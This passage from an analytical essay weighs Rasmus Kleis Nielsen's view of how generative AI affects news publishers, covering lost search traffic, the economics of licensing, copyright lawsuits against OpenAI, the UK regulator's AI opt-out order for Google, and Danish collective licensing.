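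In a Reuters Institute survey of 280 news executives in 51 countries, respondents forecast that search traffic would fall by another 43 percent within three years.

### What Nielsen has said about lost traffic

Nielsen doesn't appear to have published his own estimate of how many visits publishers lose to AI Overviews, or a forecast like the executives'. In his 2024 essay he wrote that generative AI would accelerate the decline of most publishers' revenue and relevance, but he didn't single out search referrals as the cause. He was at least as concerned that publishers would use AI to produce more news that people could easily get elsewhere.

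Nielsen comes closest to a verdict in the 2025 survey report, which he wrote with two co-authors. They said that AI search had clearly affected some publishers and some kinds of content, but that Chartbeat's data suggested the feared impact "has not yet hit the industry at large". They added that a material effect on search referrals remained possible. Chartbeat's later figures show Google Search page views down by a third in a year, which makes the judgement about the industry at large look out of date, at least for search. That judgement is easier to defend for total traffic in 2025.

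In 2026 Nielsen made a different point on LinkedIn. In Simon's paraphrase, AI is reducing the use of search as well as news, because people who use AI for information say they now use search engines less, and report a larger drop for search than for news. These are again self-reports, and browsing data suggest a smaller change. PPC Land reported that AI tools accounted for less than 2 percent of desktop web visits in the United States and Europe in the year to March 2026. Both can be true, because one chatbot conversation may replace several searches and the browsing data leave out phones.

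If Nielsen is right, removing AI Overviews wouldn't bring back all the lost visits, because some people would ask ChatGPT instead of returning to Google's list of links. Agarwal and Sen's experiment can't settle the question, since it changed only what people saw on Google.

Publishers that refuse to deal with AI companies may also lose readers. Zhao and Berman found that when large publishers told AI companies' crawlers to stay off their sites, weekly visits fell by about 7 percent within six weeks. The drop came before AI Overviews, and the estimate for human readers alone is less certain.

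Chartbeat's figures fit Nielsen's advice to make something people will seek out. Large publishers, which tend to have well-known names and readers who come to them directly, lost least from search. Small publishers need loyal readers more, but losing search visits makes it harder to build that loyalty.

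## Can lawsuits, politics or joint negotiation strengthen publishers' hand?

Nielsen doubts that most publishers who can't win back lost readers can make AI companies pay instead, and his reasons predate AI. In *How the news ecosystem might look like*, he wrote that publishers lost most of their control over distribution to the internet, and then most of their control over discovery, meaning how people come across a story, to platforms. Services that let anyone post material also began to challenge their control of content, and he expected generative AI to "supercharge" that challenge.

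He also thinks much of the public sees most news as "largely commoditised, generic, and highly substitutable" and will give it little attention and even less money. He expected many publishers to use AI to produce more of this news more cheaply, which would lower the value of all but the most distinctive journalism.

Nielsen states all of those steps himself, but he was describing readers, not AI companies deciding whom to license. In his Nieman Lab essay, he predicts that AI companies won't want to pay most publishers, but he doesn't give substitutability as the reason. Together, the two essays make a stronger argument than either makes alone, though connecting them this way is an inference.

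The most a publisher can charge an AI company is roughly what the company would lose by doing without that publisher's work. Suppose five outlets each publish a short report on the same council press conference. A chatbot needs only one of those reports to answer a question about the meeting. If one outlet asks for $1,000, another can ask for $500, and the price can fall almost to zero because all five have already written their stories.

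Copyright protects the wording of the newspaper's maternity ward investigation but not the facts it found. A chatbot can therefore use a rival's rewrite instead, sometimes within hours of publication, which makes it harder for the newspaper to charge more for an exclusive. Experts quoted in Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* said that publishers suing AI companies must show that chatbots use their prose, or that AI is diluting the market for human-made journalism.

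### Is journalism cheap, or do AI companies just not pay for it?

A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the New York Times, explains the low payments differently. In the June 2026 speech that the Reuters Institute published, he said that AI companies pay for engineers, chips and electricity but take articles without consent. Private AI investment in the United States reached nearly $350 billion in 2025, and he estimated that less than half of 1 percent of it goes to the people and companies whose work supplies the data, which would be under $1.75 billion for all the creative industries. He also said the Times was the largest source of proprietary data in one major training dataset.

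If Sulzberger is right, low payments don't show that journalism has little value to AI companies, because a buyer who can take something for free has little reason to offer a fair price. This is a serious objection to treating Nielsen's forecast as a measure of what news is worth.

Nielsen's argument offers a partial answer. Sulzberger cited OpenAI's admission that it would be "impossible" to train leading models without copyrighted material. That shows OpenAI needs a great deal of copyrighted work, but not that it needs any particular newspaper. The Times spent more than $2 billion on its journalism in 2025 and is the kind of distinctive publisher that Nielsen treats as an exception. Its value to AI companies is weak evidence of the value of a paper that mostly rewrites agency reports.

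Sulzberger agrees with Nielsen on several points. He said that many news organisations had "commoditized themselves" by chasing search and social media algorithms with clickbait and aggregation. He told publishers to concentrate on original reporting and on readers who come to them directly, and he doubted that licensing would make up for what they lose to AI products. But he also wants publishers to sue, lobby and organise, whereas Nielsen wants them to stop waiting for AI companies' money.

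Courtney Radsch, who co-wrote the Open Markets Institute report on AI licensing, disputes the idea that AI companies can do without publishers. She argues in Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) that the leverage "runs both ways", because AI systems need a continuous supply of good new material and get worse if the newsrooms producing it close. The press conference example leaves out this risk to the supply of news. If the newspaper stops investigating, chatbots will eventually have no new rewrites of its investigations to use.

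But although AI companies collectively depend on news, no single company has much reason to pay for it. If OpenAI paid enough to keep a local newsroom open, its competitors could use the facts that newsroom uncovered without contributing, so each company would do better if another paid. Radsch doesn't rely on voluntary deals to solve this. She reports that publishers with direct deals at first got noticeably more clicks from AI services than those without, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the end of 2025 as click rates from AI fell about sixfold.

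She also objects to pricing retrieval separately from training. A model can write a useful answer from today's story only because its developer trained it on earlier ones, so in her view a publisher that charges only for retrieval is letting the developer train on its work for free.

### What the lawsuits have produced

Nielsen has said very little about the lawsuits. In the Nieman Lab essay, he predicted in half a sentence that they and the industry's lobbying "will likely drag on". He didn't say who should win or whether AI training is fair use. His posts on rasmuskleis.bsky.social between early October and mid-November 2025 discuss media subsidies, digital sovereignty and how people use AI, but not the copyright cases.

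He was right about the delay. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and in April 2025 its case joined about a dozen similar ones before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In July 2026 news outlets were asking for sanctions against OpenAI (Euronews, *News outlets seek sanctions against OpenAI in copyright battle*, 2026). The parties did not ask Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial until September (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November. The parties' last briefs were due the same day, with oral argument to follow (Albanese, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). By June 2026 the case had cost the Times more than $20 million, about as much as Amazon pays it in a year.

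OpenAI argues that training is transformative because its software analyses articles to learn from them and doesn't republish them. Its expert found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The low rate helps OpenAI answer the charge that ChatGPT reproduces articles. It matters less to the publishers' other complaints, because OpenAI still copied whole articles to train its models, and a summary can replace an article without repeating any of its sentences.

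The court could also treat retrieval differently from training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and backed neither side, told Stein that training was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not, Rijo reports. If Stein agreed, publishers would have little claim to payment for the use of their archives in training, but a much stronger claim when AI answers reproduce the day's news.

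Earlier rulings in cases against other AI companies have partly favored each side. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. News publishers can't treat that figure as a price for training, because the settlement covered piracy claims and AI companies collected most news articles from the open web.

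The same week, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had shown too little harm to the market for their books. But he suggested that authors could win with better evidence that AI was flooding the market with competing works. That evidence may be hard to produce. Albanese reports that in October 2026 Stein struck out a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human ones. OpenAI had argued that the study's author failed to disclose a conflict of interest over funding, which the author denies.

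A German court was less favourable to OpenAI, ruling in November 2025 that the company had infringed copyright in song lyrics its models had memorised. But lyrics are short and appear on many websites, so a model is more likely to memorise them than an ordinary news story.

Even an undecided lawsuit can give publishers some leverage, because a small chance of losing billions is a good reason for an AI company to settle. The news publishers in the OpenAI case claim rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. American copyright law ordinarily sets a minimum of $750 per infringed work for publishers entitled to such damages, so a complete victory could in theory cost OpenAI and Microsoft at least $8.1 billion. The real figure could be far lower, since a court can count a whole newspaper issue as one work.

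Tobitt reported that Folha's deal with OpenAI settled the newspaper's lawsuit. Folha is one of Brazil's largest newspapers, so the deal fits OpenAI's pattern of signing with leading national publishers.

Publishers that can't afford to sue alone can sue together and share the cost. In June 2026, nearly 400 local American newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft (Constantin, 2026, *400 newspapers sue OpenAI and Microsoft over AI*). USA Today's owner and several of its newspapers sued OpenAI in October (Law360, *USA Today Adds To Pile Of Newspaper Suits Against OpenAI*). A joint suit at least gives a local paper a claim when it has no prospect of a licensing offer, but that claim would be worth much less if Judge Stein found both training and retrieval to be fair use.

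### Favours, rules and subsidies

Dramatic political intervention might change publishers' prospects, but Nielsen asked whether they could expect it, or should even seek it, from politicians they say they hold to account. He also asked whether the American news media would want to rely on "favors from the incoming Trump administration." He didn't explain the danger, but a newspaper that needs a politician's help to survive has a reason to go easy on that politician.

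The Trump administration intervened on OpenAI's side on 1 September 2026, when the Justice Department told Stein's court that training AI on publishers' work was fair use. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department argued that obstacles to a strong American AI industry threaten national security, and that licensing costs would give the largest technology companies an oligopoly on training models. A spokesperson for the Times replied that the administration was siding with a handful of trillion-dollar companies. *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (PayAuthors, 2026) reports that the publishers asked Stein to give the statement no weight because it ignored the evidence in the case and the views of the US Copyright Office. Stein doesn't have to follow the statement, but Nielsen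 was right to doubt that American publishers could count on help from this government.

British publishers have done better. On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority, the country's competition regulator, ordered Google to let them keep their content out of its AI search features. The regulator called this a "world first", Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Publishers that opt out keep their ranking in ordinary search, and Google will offer the controls worldwide, according to Stan (2026). Google must also explain how its AI uses publishers' content, give them figures on how users engage with it, and take reasonable steps to credit them. The law firm Steptoe notes in *The Tiger Awakes* that the rule goes further than the European Union's equivalent.

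Until then, a publisher that wanted to stay out of AI Overviews risked losing ordinary search visits as well. The regulator, the CMA, said the rule would give publishers "stronger bargaining power", and in principle it does, because publishers need to be able to withhold their content in order to bargain over it. Google said that letting publishers opt out page by page would take the full nine-month implementation period, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights*.

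However, the rule doesn't require Google to pay, and the power to opt out is worth less when other publishers have similar news. If the regional newspaper opts out and a rival doesn't, Google can answer the question about the maternity ward from the rival's version. The newspaper then loses its link in the AI Overview, while the summary still appears above its headline. Opting out will help most where a publisher has material nobody else can match, or where many publishers do it together.

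Nielsen's essay didn't account for this kind of intervention. A regulator is using special powers over dominant digital companies to do less than he thought necessary, but publishers can use the opt-out without asking a minister for a favour each time. The intervention came about eighteen months after his essay, and it is still unclear whether it will bring publishers any money.

Nielsen doesn't oppose public support for news in principle. He chaired a Danish government commission on the future of media subsidies, which published its report in October 2025. The following month he wrote an essay about Denmark's approach for the Reuters Institute, and in a post introducing it he said that six questions must be answered about any subsidy: what should be distributed, to whom, how, on what basis, why, and "so what?" He seems to consider public money defensible when a government states openly who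 qualifies and for what purpose. But taxpayers would fund such subsidies, and providing them is different from intervening in a commercial dispute, so his work on them doesn't show that he would support forcing AI companies to pay.

### Negotiating as one

Collective licensing, in which one organisation negotiates and collects payment for many publishers, would change the bargaining in the press conference example. An AI company can play five competing outlets off against each other, but if all five sell through the same organisation, the company must deal with it or do without any of their reports. A whole country's journalism is harder to replace than one newspaper's version of the news.

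Denmark is a test of joint negotiation. Karen Rønde runs DPCMO, an organisation that represents 99 percent of the Danish news industry, from local newspapers to public broadcasters. In an early 2025 essay for Project Syndicate, she argued that publishers, journalists and photographers must speak with one voice so that technology companies can't "divide and rule". The Danish culture ministry first authorised DPCMO to license publishers' rights to search engines, social media and news apps, and extended this to AI companies in May 2024.

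By then or soon afterwards, DPCMO had signed interim agreements with every search engine on the Danish market, including Google and Bing. Rønde gave no amounts, but the agreements covered small publishers that would have struggled to get a meeting with Google by themselves. Other companies refused. Apple made its News app unavailable in Denmark after DPCMO and its allies reported the company to the police. Meta and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, stayed out of mediation and said the relevant parts of European copyright law didn't apply to their services.

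OpenAI wouldn't negotiate either. The culture minister appointed a mediator in February 2025, but the mediator stepped down after OpenAI refused to take part, according to Rønde (2026) in *A united Danish media industry takes OpenAI to court*. Rønde announced the lawsuit on 27 February 2026, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December.

The Danish case relies partly on when OpenAI copied the articles. European law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner opts out. Denmark didn't add that exception to its law until the summer of 2023. DPCMO says OpenAI trained on Danish articles until at least the summer of 2024, and that its members couldn't opt out until at least the summer of 2023. If so, OpenAI will find it harder to use the exception to defend copying from before they could opt out. The suit also covers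 what ChatGPT reproduces in its answers.

Rønde's experience shows that negotiating jointly can solve one of the problems in Nielsen's account, because it stops publishers from undercutting each other. It doesn't stop a company from leaving the market, as Apple did with its News app, or from using the articles anyway, as DPCMO accuses OpenAI of doing. Her organisation succeeded with search engines, where European law gives publishers a fairly clear right to payment, and failed where companies disputed that they owed anything. Denmark is also a small market, so a company can risk losing Danish news more easily than all news in English.

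Rønde therefore wants compulsory "final offer" arbitration. Each side names a price and the arbitrator must choose one of the two, which discourages extreme offers. Because the process is compulsory, a company can't refuse to negotiate. Radsch favours statutory licensing, in which the law permits AI companies to use the work at set rates, with an opt-out for publishers that prefer their own deals. Either would help publishers with little bargaining power, because they would no longer need a willing buyer. But both depend on legislation, so proposing them comes close to conceding Nielsen's point that publishers need political help.

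Nielsen doesn't appear to have said what he thinks of collective licensing. His argument doesn't rule it out, because he is describing how easily people can replace much of the news, which would be less of a problem for an organisation selling nearly all of it than for a single publisher.

It can be hard to get the strongest publishers to join a coalition. IAC, the parent company of Dotdash Meredith, once tried to build one to negotiate AI licences in the United States. The Columbia Journalism Review reported in 2024 that the effort collapsed because the publishers' commercial interests conflicted, and that Dotdash Meredith signed with OpenAI alone. David Buttle, the publishing consultant, said in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* that publishers are fragmented, while the buyers are a handful of companies with "endless resources". A large publisher that expects a good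 offer may lose money by sharing a negotiator with weaker ones, but without the large publishers a coalition has much less content to withhold.
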